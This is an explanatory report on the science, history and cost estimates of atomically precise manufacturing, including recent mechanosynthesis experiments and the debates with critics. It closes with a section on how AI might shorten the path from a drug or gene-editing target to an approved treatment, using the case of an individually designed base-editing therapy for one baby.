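That would take about 5 × 10^15 devices, because a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms and a device that places a million atoms a second would place 10^10 in the time allowed. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms (Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*), so 5 × 10^15 arms made of carbon would weigh only about 0.4 grams. Conveyors, motors, frames and cooling would add much more. Drexler expects nanofactories to make the parts for more nanofactories, so scale-up could be quick once the first one worked.

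Ordinary nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes fine powders for coatings and carbon nanotubes made in bulk. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* (2022) recounts that the initiative's planners first described the essence of the field as building large structures atom by atom. Computer chips don't qualify either, because chip factories still handle atoms in bulk and each transistor contains tens of thousands of them.

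### Why the machines should be small and stiff

Small machines can work fast because their parts travel short distances. At one metre per second, a factory robot whose hand moves one metre makes one movement a second, while an arm that moves its hand 100 nanometres makes 10 million. Small rotating parts can also spin faster before they break. The stress in a spinning ring depends on the speed of its rim, so a ring a million times smaller can make a million times as many turns per second under the same stress.

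Stiffness matters because heat makes every part jiggle. The typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B × T / k_s)

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k_s is the stiffness of the part that holds the molecule. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of 0.02 nanometres. A tool that stiff would miss its target by more than 0.1 nanometres in a given direction only about once in a million attempts. If the part were 100 times floppier, the typical displacement would be 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond, and the tool would often hit the wrong atom.

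Drexler and his followers therefore favour diamond and similar materials, which have strong bonds in all three dimensions. Even diamond becomes rubbery in parts a few atoms wide, but Works in Progress considers it still usable.

### What the ribosome proves

Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins in the specified order. They show that a machine about 25 nanometres across can follow a program, make complex products and help to make more machines like itself. They also build proteins much faster than bulk chemistry does. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory synthesiser takes 2.5 minutes to add each one, about 300 times as long.

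But ribosomes work only in water and within a narrow temperature range. They rely on the right molecules drifting into place instead of carrying them there. They make flexible chains that fold into useful shapes, and no ribosome has made anything like diamond. A device in *Nanosystems* would also have to work about 500,000 times faster than a human ribosome, in a dry environment and with far more reactive molecules.

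Works in Progress compares this gap to the one between birds and aeroplanes. Birds proved that heavy objects could fly, but machines with flapping wings had little success. Similarly, a ribosome is good evidence that some form of programmable molecular manufacturing is possible, but weak evidence for Drexler's version.

### Moving atoms with microscopes

The "hard" route starts with the scanning probe microscope, an instrument whose sharp tip can image a surface and move single atoms on it. The most common type for this work is the scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM. It holds the tip less than a nanometre from the surface and applies a voltage, so a tiny current crosses the gap. The current falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens, which lets the instrument trace the bumps made by individual atoms.

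| Year | Researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, IBM | Spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel |
| 1990s | Joseph Lyding's group, Illinois, and others | Removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon with electrons |
| 2003 | Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues, Osaka | Removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical contact |
| 2012 | Michelle Simmons's group, Sydney | Built a transistor around a single phosphorus atom |
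| 2016 | Sander Otte's group, Delft | Stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms |
| 2022 | Zyvex Labs, Texas | Launched a tool that patterns silicon in pixels 0.77 nanometres wide |

IBM's xenon atoms only rested on the nickel, but the parts of a nanofactory would need covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold diamond together. The Osaka experiment was closer to Drexler's proposal because it was an early case of mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pressing molecules together at chosen places. Rintamaki calls the experiment arguably one of the most important in the field.

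In 2007 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who started the Nanofactory Collaboration, finished computing a set of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for building diamond and recharging the tools. In 2008 the physicist Philip Moriarty began a five-year experimental programme in Britain to test such ideas, but Rintamaki knew of no experiment published by 2024 that directly followed up on Freitas and Merkle's toolset.

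### The results of 2025 and 2026

The newest results come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose employees include Freitas and Merkle. The company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

CBN's main advance was to swap the roles of the microscope's probe and the surface beneath it. In an ordinary STM, researchers seldom know which atoms sit at the end of the tip, so reactions there are hard to repeat. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, gave the probe a flat silicon end and scattered tall, identical molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe and as a tool that can change it. The product grows on the end of the probe.

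To add carbon, the researchers take these steps:

1. They image a building site on the probe with one of the molecules.
2. They raise the voltage to strip an iodine atom from the molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the pair with the chosen site and set the voltage to zero.
4. They push the probe towards the molecule and pull it back, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the image changes.
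5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

The push supplies the energy that heat supplies in ordinary chemistry. Barrera and colleagues calculated that removing a hydrogen atom at a wide separation requires crossing a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, which is far too high to cross near absolute zero. The barrier disappears as the gap closes.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place nine carbon pairs in an X. They also added pairs on top of earlier ones to form chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence from bare silicon.

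| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Silicon coated with hydrogen | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair | Prepared site on coated silicon | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen a chain beside a finished one | Coated silicon | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
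| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The perfect score in the last row came from a tool with carbon in place of one germanium atom, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. Blue and colleagues attribute the improvement to this substitution, but they also shortened the tool's legs, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Even after 163 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.

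These rates are high for single reactions but far too low for making a machine part. At 93% per step, about one attempt in a thousand would get through 100 steps without an error. A diamond cube only 18 nanometres wide has about a million atoms, and an even chance of building it flawlessly, one atom at a time, would require an error rate below one in a million. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement. The microscope already shows the result of each step, and Blue and colleagues managed to remove some stray silicon atoms.

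CBN released all three papers as preprints, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the work. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin, or −269°C, although silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin. The researchers need a new tool molecule for each transfer.

The next step on this route is to build a solid three-dimensional structure, several layers thick, with every atom in its planned place. Later steps would be to develop tools that a machine can recharge, moving parts, and enough tips working in parallel to make a useful quantity. Automation is already advancing. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such a system could run more experiments and choose them better, but at one flawless operation per second it would still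 take more than a billion billion years to place a kilogram of carbon.

### Building with proteins and DNA

The "soft" route starts with molecules that assemble themselves in water. Drexler proposed it in 1981 and still preferred it in 2015. Its advantage is that a test tube can hold trillions of copies of a molecular device, while each microscope has one probe.

DNA is the easiest material to design with, because its two strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at Caltech invented DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a planned shape. In 2010 Ned Seeman's group in New York built a molecular assembly line. A DNA walker moved past three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to it or not, so the line could make eight products. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm to chosen positions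 within milliseconds, and in 2022 Hendrik Dietz's group, also in Munich, made a rotary motor from DNA. The unsigned newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists rules for folding origami faster and with higher yields among the latest advances.

Proteins are harder to design but do more chemistry. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed a protein in 2003 with a shape unknown in nature. In 2023 it published RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates new protein structures to specification, and in 2025 it reported newly designed enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. AI has probably helped this route more than the other one so far, because models could train on the same archive of protein structures as AlphaFold.

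Drexler's next step would be a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in solution. Light would control its head, which would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective group from a chosen spot on the product, and a building block drifting in the water would attach there, so the head wouldn't have to pick up and place molecules. Works in Progress describes a version with a DNA scaffold and synthetic molecules called spiroligomers. DNA machines have already performed some of the motions, but nobody has demonstrated a printer that builds varied three-dimensional objects this way.

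Drexler concedes that a printer made of DNA and protein would be too floppy to place single atoms. It would have to make stiffer parts for a second printer, which would make still stiffer parts for a third. Designers would gradually switch from letting molecules drift into place to moving them mechanically, perhaps controlling a molecule's position first and leaving its orientation to chance collisions. Eventually they could remove the surrounding water. This last step is the least developed part of the plan, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, that he had not written extensively about it.

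### Smalley, Jones and Drexler

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, made two famous objections to atomically precise manufacturing in 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction means controlling about ten atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and stay stuck to it.

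According to Rintamaki, Drexler answered that researchers had already placed individual atoms in experiments, and that a tool needs only a few atoms at its tip. Drexler also objected that he had never proposed the "universal assembler", able to build anything, that Smalley was attacking. In their last exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions precisely, but argued that they need water and so cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted.

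CBN's results count against the fat fingers objection, because one tool was enough to steer each reaction. They also count against Smalley's point about water, because the experiments took place in a vacuum. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article sympathetic to Drexler, argues that these results begin to settle the dispute. Sticky fingers turned out to be a real problem, but better design can reduce it. On bare silicon, the carbon pair often stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom away with it. On hydrogen-coated silicon with a prepared site, this happened perhaps once in 351 attempts.

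The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, accepts that molecular machines are possible but doubts that they should look like tiny factories. In a 2005 list of challenges, he pointed out that the surfaces of very small objects tend to rearrange themselves, so a part may not keep its designed shape. He also worried about random motion, friction, and how to bring in molecules without letting in contaminants. Cells use random motion, so he thinks engineers would do better to imitate them. He is particularly sceptical that soft machines could ever build hard ones.

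Drexler proposes to limit random motion by making parts stiff, and his calculations allow for some errors. To keep surface atoms from rearranging, designers can choose stable shapes and cap loose bonds with hydrogen. Experiments partly support both Drexler and Jones. When Blue and colleagues removed neighbouring silicon atoms, the remaining atoms sometimes paired up in new ways without a further push, as Jones would have expected. But Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs on coated silicon over days to weeks. Those tests were at 4 kelvin, where a part of a given stiffness moves about a ninth as far as at room temperature, so they provide little evidence about how a desktop nanofactory would behave.

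### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

Congress asked for an independent opinion, and the National Research Council gave one in *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the council's committee found no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. The committee thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments to find out.

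The committee gave the subject only four pages, and both sides could quote its verdict. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that the Society also gave the question little space and seemed to be judging the looser ideas in *Engines of Creation*. For a few reactions, researchers have now run the experiments that the American committee wanted. These provide measured error rates, but not yet useful figures for speed or energy use.

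A year later, the research organisation Battelle, which helps to run several US national laboratories, and the Foresight Nanotech Institute published *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap for reaching atomically precise manufacturing from existing laboratory techniques. KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008) reports that more than 70 researchers and business leaders worked on it over three years. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing* quotes Paul Burrows of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who wrote that the roadmap addressed a "vision gap" by suggesting small steps between current methods and large-scale manufacturing.

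Rintamaki says that the roadmap never received funding. The US military research agency DARPA did invite proposals in 2007 for making nanoscale structures with microscope tips, but no large programme aimed at a nanofactory followed. Drexler blames the slow progress since then partly on the lack of agreement about feasibility and about which route to take. Jones thinks the science is very hard. His explanation would look stronger if a well-funded programme had tried and failed, but there has been no such programme.

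### What is still unsettled

Chemists can now steer some reactions with mechanical force, so the dispute has shifted to whether engineers can build a whole system that way. Nobody knows how many useful materials this method would work for. Moriarty, who favours the hard route, expected it to work for only a limited range, and CBN has so far placed carbon on silicon but has not built diamond.

It is also unclear whether a nanofactory could make everything it needs. CBN's chemists synthesise their tool molecules in bulk, and workers etch the silicon probes with ordinary chip-making methods. A nanofactory that depended on conventional industry for even one scarce component could still be valuable, but the supply of that component would limit how fast nanofactories multiplied.

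The speed and efficiency claims in *Nanosystems* are the least tested. A working nanofactory that ran 10,000 times slower than predicted would prove Drexler right about the principle, but it would take about three years to make a one-kilogram object. It could make tiny, valuable things such as sensors or computer parts, but it would be too slow to make cars.

Many of the remaining steps must be done in order. Engineers can simulate a bearing today, but they can't test a real one until somebody can build solid parts, and they can't measure how often a molecular assembly line breaks down until they have built one.

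## Estimates of the time and cost of building a nanofactory

Since the 1980s, supporters of the nanofactory have predicted when one would be built, and the best-known predicted dates that have passed were too early. Later estimates give probabilities or are calculated from the work needed to build a first machine, but they still depend heavily on guesses.

### Predictions that can be checked

At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the same kind of support as biotechnology had. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that major applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. According to Elon University, he told Wired a year later that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, and that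 a million of the day's supercomputers would then fit in a pocket.

Neither happened. In 2015 the fastest computer in the world filled a large hall, and a million of the fastest machines of 1993 would still have outperformed it. But Drexler gave his fifteen-year estimate when asked about a well-funded programme, and no such programme followed, so the missed date doesn't show how long one would have taken.

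Zyvex Labs' *Molecular Nanotechnology*, a white paper from a company set up to build such machines, made a bolder prediction, calling the technology "almost certain" within twenty years and possible much sooner with directed research. The paper has no clear date. It cites a June 1999 hearing, but it had been updated by 2010, the last year in its copyright line. The prediction has failed if the twenty years began in 1999, but it has until 2030 if they began in 2010.

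The white paper also divided the work into five phases, which can be used to measure progress. In the first phase, companies would sell positioning tools and build precise structures of fewer than a hundred atoms, one at a time. Later phases would bring materials in bulk, complex objects, computers and finally autonomous devices. CBN's 2026 cross of nine carbon pairs belongs to the first phase.

In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, pollution and disease. Just over three years of the decade remain, and nobody has yet used molecular assembly to build even a simple machine part.

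Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote in *Unbounding the Future* (1991) that no one knew when the technology would arrive, because the laws of nature do not determine timetables. They thought the date would depend on which goals people chose to pursue and, above all, which tools they chose to develop.

### Snodin's probabilities

Ben Snodin, a researcher with a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, published probabilities and his reasoning in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). He defined "advanced nanotechnology" partly by its price and speed. It would make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery would produce a kilogram of goods within three days. Drexler had claimed $1 per kilogram and three hours.

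Snodin put the chance that this is physically possible at 20% to 70%. He reached the range in three steps:

1. He gave a 50% chance that complex factories of stiff, atomically precise machines are possible at all.
2. If they are, he gave a 10% to 50% chance that they could also meet the targets for price and speed, which makes 5% to 25% overall.
3. He then roughly tripled this figure, because his definition also covers machines quite unlike Drexler's.

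In favour of feasibility, Snodin noted that the technology needs no new physics and that nobody has shown it to be impossible. But the machines might be too unreliable or too costly to maintain. A critic who replied to his post doubted that the lack of a refutation meant much, since scientists who think the idea is hopeless have little to gain from disproving it.

Snodin's median date for the technology, if it is feasible, is 2110. He guessed that researchers had made about 10% of the necessary progress in the previous 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so finishing by 2110 would require progress to average about 3.6 times its past rate. His reasons for expecting faster progress included better molecular modelling and the possibility that someone would finally fund a targeted programme. The economist Robin Hanson was more pessimistic, guessing in 2013 that it would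 take 100 to 300 years.

For the period up to 2040, Snodin separated futures with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by then without transformative AI coming first. For the other case he multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%

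Together these give his overall figure of 4% to 5%.

The first factor looks low compared with some forecasts from 2026. In July the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. That implies at least a 50% chance by 2040, which would raise Snodin's 3% to at least 10%. The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply only roughly a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 and less by 2040, so the product would stay below 8%. These forecasts are for AI that matches human abilities, which might take years to transform the economy.

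An earlier AI date should also raise the 40%, because it leaves more time before 2040. But this factor is a guess about how much AI can speed up the work, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

Snodin called his own numbers "very made up and not stable". His former colleague Daniel Eth independently guessed a 1% chance of nanotechnology by 2040 without advanced AI first. The critic put the chance below 1 in 10,000, because a small number of researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row. All three think it unlikely, but their guesses differ by a factor of more than 100.

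Snodin also estimated that the world was spending between $10 million and $100 million a year on work aimed fairly well at the goal, mostly at Zyvex and on CBN's project. A programme with the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would spend about $120 billion a year, at least 1,200 times as much.

Most of the spending went on scanning probe microscopes. Snodin considered this the less promising route, though he said this mainly reflected the views of people around him. He also said that if the work proved easier than it looked, the most likely reason was perhaps surprisingly quick progress with microscopes. CBN's results from 2025 and 2026 are a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

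### Turner's calculation

In *Cost Estimates*, Turner (2025) tried to avoid such judgements by counting operations. Philip Turner, a software developer who was then a student at Virginia Tech, wrote the estimate in four days and published it online without peer review. He was also promoting his own alternative to CBN's hardware, and wrote in the comments that he hoped to discourage investors from funding CBN. Readers can check his arithmetic, but his choice of inputs needs some caution.

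The goal is a first self-copying machine, a device less than a thousandth of a millimetre across that could place atoms accurately enough to build another like itself. Microscope probes would build it atom by atom. The time this takes is

atoms per machine × reactions per atom × operations per reaction × seconds per operation × design attempts ÷ probes working in parallel

An operation is one small step, such as moving the probe and taking a measurement. For microscopes with fast sensors, Turner used these values:

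| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms per machine | 40 million | 204 million | The robot arm in *Nanosystems* plus housing; a sealed design by Freitas and Merkle |
| Reactions per atom | 1.55 | 3.91 | Simulated building sequences |
| Operations per reaction | 80 | 600 | CBN's reported pace; a systematic search for the right spot |
| Seconds per operation | 0.0006 | 0.01 | Published microscope speeds |
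| Design attempts | 11 | 200 | Apollo missions up to the first landing; a guess |

With the low values, one probe could build a machine in about 3 million seconds, or 34 days:

40 million × 1.55 × 80 × 0.0006 ≈ 3 million seconds

Eleven attempts would take just over a year. With the high values, a single probe would take about 150 years to build one machine. At that rate, making 200 attempts within five years would need about 6,000 probes.

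Turner chose the deadlines of two and five years and used the formula to calculate how many probes each would require. He then repeated the calculation for slower instruments, extending the deadline where even the largest practical number of probes could not meet it.

| Instrument | Seconds per operation | Probes | Years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sensors | 0.0006–0.01 | 1–6,000 | 2–5 | About $1 million–$460 million |
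| Sensors that show single bonds | 0.2 | 170–20,000 | 2–30 | $3.5 million–$40 billion |
| Today's slow positioning | 60 | 3,500–20,000 | 30–1,300 | $540 million–$1.7 trillion |

The first total is the sum of Turner's separate room-temperature figures for equipment, power and staff. Turner gives the other totals himself, assuming that the microscopes don't recycle their liquid helium.

### Why money does not repair slow positioning

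Most probe microscopes move their tips with piezoelectric ceramics, which change length when a voltage is applied. The ceramic keeps creeping after each movement, so the researcher has to wait for it to settle. Turner uses a settling time of 60 seconds, taken from a patent. At 80 operations per reaction, a researcher completes six reactions in an eight-hour day.

A sponsor can buy more microscopes, but Turner assumes that each one must build a part of at least 10,000 atoms, because splitting the machine into smaller pieces would leave too many to join. A 40-million-atom machine therefore has at most 4,000 parts. With one microscope working on each part around the clock, the machine takes as long as a single part:

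10,000 × 1.55 × 80 × 60 ≈ 74 million seconds, or 2.4 years

If engineers need eleven attempts and must wait for the results of each before starting the next, the work takes 26 years. With 3.91 reactions per atom and 200 attempts, it takes about 1,200 years, slightly less than Turner's rounded figure. Work on the smaller machine could not make use of 5,000 microscopes.

The budget is modest by comparison. Even $1.7 trillion is only $1.3 billion a year, and most of it is for helium. Recycling the helium would reduce the total to about $300 billion but would not shorten the project. Turner says the world could afford the project, but the positioning is too slow.

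Turner allows only four to six probes in each vacuum chamber, because each probe needs its own electronics, which take up space and require wiring. Engineers could in principle put thousands of probes on a chip, which would make each one cheaper. But if 1,024 probes share 64 control wires, they all have to follow the same instructions, and a probe whose reaction fails needs different instructions from its neighbours.

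The result depends on CBN's actual speed. The figure of six reactions a day comes from leaks, and elsewhere Turner mentions up to 100. At 100 a day, the same method gives between 1.5 and 71 years. The long estimate also assumes that engineers finish each failed machine before learning anything from it. They might find many faults by testing the first few parts, and they could reuse parts that worked. Turner acknowledges that reuse would help but leaves it out to be cautious.

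### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is failed reactions. Turner assumes that workers can correct errors, make them rare or tolerate them, because nobody knows how to reduce failure rates from the roughly one in ten seen in experiments to the one in 10^15 predicted by theory.

The smallest machine needs 62 million reactions. At the 93% success rate that Cowie and colleagues reported for adding carbon pairs, more than 4 million of them would fail. If workers could repeat each failed reaction, the repeats would add about 8% to the time. But if one failure ruined a part, almost no 10,000-atom part would be finished, so the estimate depends on reliable repair.

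Turner also took pump prices from memory and guessed the price of the chamber walls. He estimated that a vacuum chamber would cost $17,000 to $36,000, but reports that commercial microscope systems cost over $1 million. At $1 million per probe, the 6,000 probes would cost $6 billion instead of about $120 million. Few private sponsors could afford that, but it is still a small sum for a national crash programme.

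Some preparatory work must come before the two to five years. Turner wanted to replace the ceramics with lithium niobate, a crystal he expected to move without creeping. He allowed one person-year to show that a microscope built this way works, then three years for a small team to demonstrate the chemistry. If these steps are done in sequence, the first self-copying machine would take six to nine years, even with fast sensors. In April 2025 he had not proved that the new microscope would work, and he advised against investing large sums until someone had.

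He proposed to raise the spending in steps:

| Stage | Approximate investment | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope in open air | $10,000 | Positioning without creep |
| One vacuum system | $1 million | Building with atoms |
| Ten systems | $10 million | A manipulator that moves in one direction |
| 100 systems | $100 million | A manipulator that moves in three directions |

After that, Turner would ask for roughly a billion dollars to build a whole self-copying machine. A sponsor could stop after any stage, and the first two, which together would cost about $1 million, would test the most important assumptions. But the list leaves out some hard problems. Turner doubts that the early products could be sold at a profit, and he admits that nobody knows whether a nanoscale positioner would be accurate enough to copy itself.

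A self-copying machine would be a first working version, not a nanofactory. The smallest one would weigh less than a millionth of a billionth of a gram, so reaching one kilogram would take about 60 doublings. If each machine performed a million reactions a second, as *Nanosystems* suggests, it could copy itself in about a minute, and all 60 doublings would take about an hour. At 100 reactions a second, each doubling would take a week, and all 60 would take about 14 months. Both estimates assume a perfect supply of raw materials and machines that never break down. Engineers would also have to design a factory that coordinates the machines and joins their products into something useful.

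### What AI could change

AI could help most with design. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor*, a practitioner's account of work on a molecular electronic device, reports that simulation methods for structures of this size were too approximate or too slow, and sometimes both. In the 2000s researchers studied single reactions with one set of methods and whole bearings or gears with another, and had little to connect the two sets.

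Better software has already narrowed this gap. In *Mechanosynthetic Build Sequences for Semiconductor Materials with Three Degree of Freedom Nanopositioners*, Turner (2024) simulated complete building sequences using a faster approximate method that calculates energies less reliably. One simulated sequence placed 40 atoms of diamond in 62 reactions. AI models trained on accurate calculations might do better. They could also help write the missing design tools, which Turner (2025), in *apm roadmap*, describes as a nanomachine equivalent of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models.

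Better designs could save time by reducing the number of attempts. Suppose microscopes still perform only six reactions every eight hours, and each reaction places few atoms, as in Turner's pessimistic case. If better simulation cut the number of attempts from 200 to 11, the project would take 65 years instead of about 1,200. A design that worked the first time would take six years. AI could therefore make up for slow microscopes if its designs were almost perfect, but engineers have no working nanomachines to check the simulations against. Real surfaces may also be disordered, which would make them much harder to simulate than a perfect crystal.

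AI could also run the microscopes. CBN's researchers reportedly supervise every reaction, so automation could triple daily output by letting the instruments run at night. Turner's estimate of 30 to 1,300 years already includes this gain, so a further one would have to come from using fewer operations per reaction. If AI recognised the right spot sooner and needed 20 operations instead of 80, the time would fall by three-quarters. It might also learn to predict some of the creep and correct for it instead of waiting.

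None of this would cut a 60-second operation to a millisecond. That would require a new positioner and a fast sensor in a microscope stiff enough not to shake. One vacuum microscope in Turner's list starts to vibrate at 1,635 cycles per second, which limits how fast its tip can move even with better software. AI could propose a better instrument, but someone would still have to build it, bake the chamber clean, and measure how often real reactions fail.

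*Unbounding the Future* uses protein research to show how much new instruments can matter. In the 1950s, working out the structure of one protein could take a scientist's whole career. By about 1990, decades before AlphaFold, better ways to obtain and study proteins had cut this to a few months in the best cases. Faster probes might also be the quickest way to make AI useful for mechanosynthesis, because AI models so far have only a few hundred published reactions to learn from.

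If AI only kept Turner's fast-sensor plan on schedule, the work would have to start between 2031 and 2034 to produce a self-copying machine by 2040. AI that arrived in 2032 might just be in time to run the project, but if it arrived in 2037, it would have to finish the work in three years.

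## How quickly AI could deliver changes to living organisms

Living cells already build complicated molecules and copy themselves, so a biologist changing an organism doesn't have to invent that machinery first, as the builder of a nanofactory would. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby less than seven months old a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. A typical new medicine takes more than a decade to develop, and most of that time passes after it has been designed.

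### The steps from target to treatment

To change a living organism, researchers first choose a target, which is the gene, protein or process they want to alter. They design a molecule or an edit that acts on it, make it, and test it in cells and animals. It then goes through trials in people, or field trials for a crop, followed by approval and delivery.

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for these steps. Their figures add up to 13.5 years, starting from the choice of a target. The table uses these figures for design, animal tests, human trials and approval. Its other entries and the judgements about AI are rough.

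| Step | Typical time for a medicine | Would AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | A year to several decades | Yes, most where good data already exist |
| Designing the molecule | 4.5 years | Yes, perhaps to a year or two |
| Making it | Months, mostly alongside the tests | A little |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | Somewhat, by replacing some tests |
| Human trials | 6.5 years | Mainly by choosing better candidates |
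| Approval | 1.5 years | The paperwork, but not the wait for evidence |
| Delivery | Years to reach most patients | A little |

If AI reduced the design time to zero and changed nothing else, the 13.5 years would fall to 9, a speed-up of only 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. Any larger speed-up depends on whether the human trials can be shortened.

According to a 2022 industry survey, bringing a new genetically modified crop trait from discovery to sale takes 16.5 years and costs $115 million. AI can suggest which gene to change, but breeders still have to cross the trait into commercial varieties and grow them for several seasons in different places. Regulators in each importing country then want to see the results. Breeders can grow about six generations of wheat a year under constant artificial light, but they need a dry summer to test drought tolerance in the field.

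### A treatment for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, a disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia, a waste product that damages the brain. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania, designed a base editor for his mutation. A base editor changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. The team packed it into tiny fat particles that travel to the liver, tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and gave KJ the first infusion on 25 February 2025, when he was 208 days old.

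AI had little to do with this speed. The researchers had rehearsed the process on other mutations before KJ was born, and Musunuru says in WBHM's *A promising genetic treatment tailor-made for a baby* that they had a solution several weeks after the birth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made an emergency exception to its usual testing requirements and cleared the treatment in about a week. In PBS's *Experimental gene editing helped a desperately ill baby thrive*, Musunuru says the treatment cost close to as much as a liver transplant, which is $800,000 or more. The companies that made the parts reportedly discounted their work, so a paying customer might be charged more.

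KJ has improved, but he is a single patient with no comparison group. A year after the first infusion, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported that he was walking and talking, could eat more protein and needed less medication. Ahrens-Nicklas said the treatment was not a cure.

Developing similar treatments for other patients has taken longer than developing KJ's. In April 2026 a team at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California was still preparing a trial for a child with a different disease, according to BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs*. In July the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) announced a federal award of up to $38.9 million over five years to turn KJ's treatment into a platform, a shared set of parts in which only the piece that matches the patient's mutation changes. NUCDF's *Baby KJ's CRISPR Treatment* (2025), from a patient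 organisation for urea cycle disorders, the group of diseases that includes KJ's, gives a hypothetical example of what a platform might achieve. In it, the first treatment costs $2 million and takes a year, and the third costs $100,000 and takes a month. Nobody has yet achieved those numbers.

Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia have also tested a more flexible method, prime editing, for seven urea cycle disorders. The hospital's *New FDA Plausible Mechanism Framework Spurs Development* (2026) reports that they corrected 30 to 40% of the faulty gene copies in liver DNA in preclinical studies. Correcting about 10% is usually enough to help a patient. The researchers want to run a single trial covering all seven disorders.

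### Approving a family of treatments

Under the older rules, each mutation needed its own product, application and trial. In 2024 Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, joked that the agency couldn't handle "three billion visits" a year, one for every letter of the genome (BioSpace, *Plug-and-play gene therapy*).

The FDA proposed three changes in 2026, which are all still drafts. The February draft would let one trial and one application cover several mutations in the same gene. Where a randomised trial is impractical, it would also let developers compare treated patients with records of how the disease normally progresses. In June the FDA (2026) described how developers could reuse manufacturing and safety data from earlier products. The October draft would save the most time. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development*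 (2026), a developer would define the limits within which a treatment's components may vary. After approval, the developer could usually add a version for a new mutation using laboratory data instead of a new trial. The FDA would still want clinical data if the link between laboratory results and effects in patients is poorly understood.

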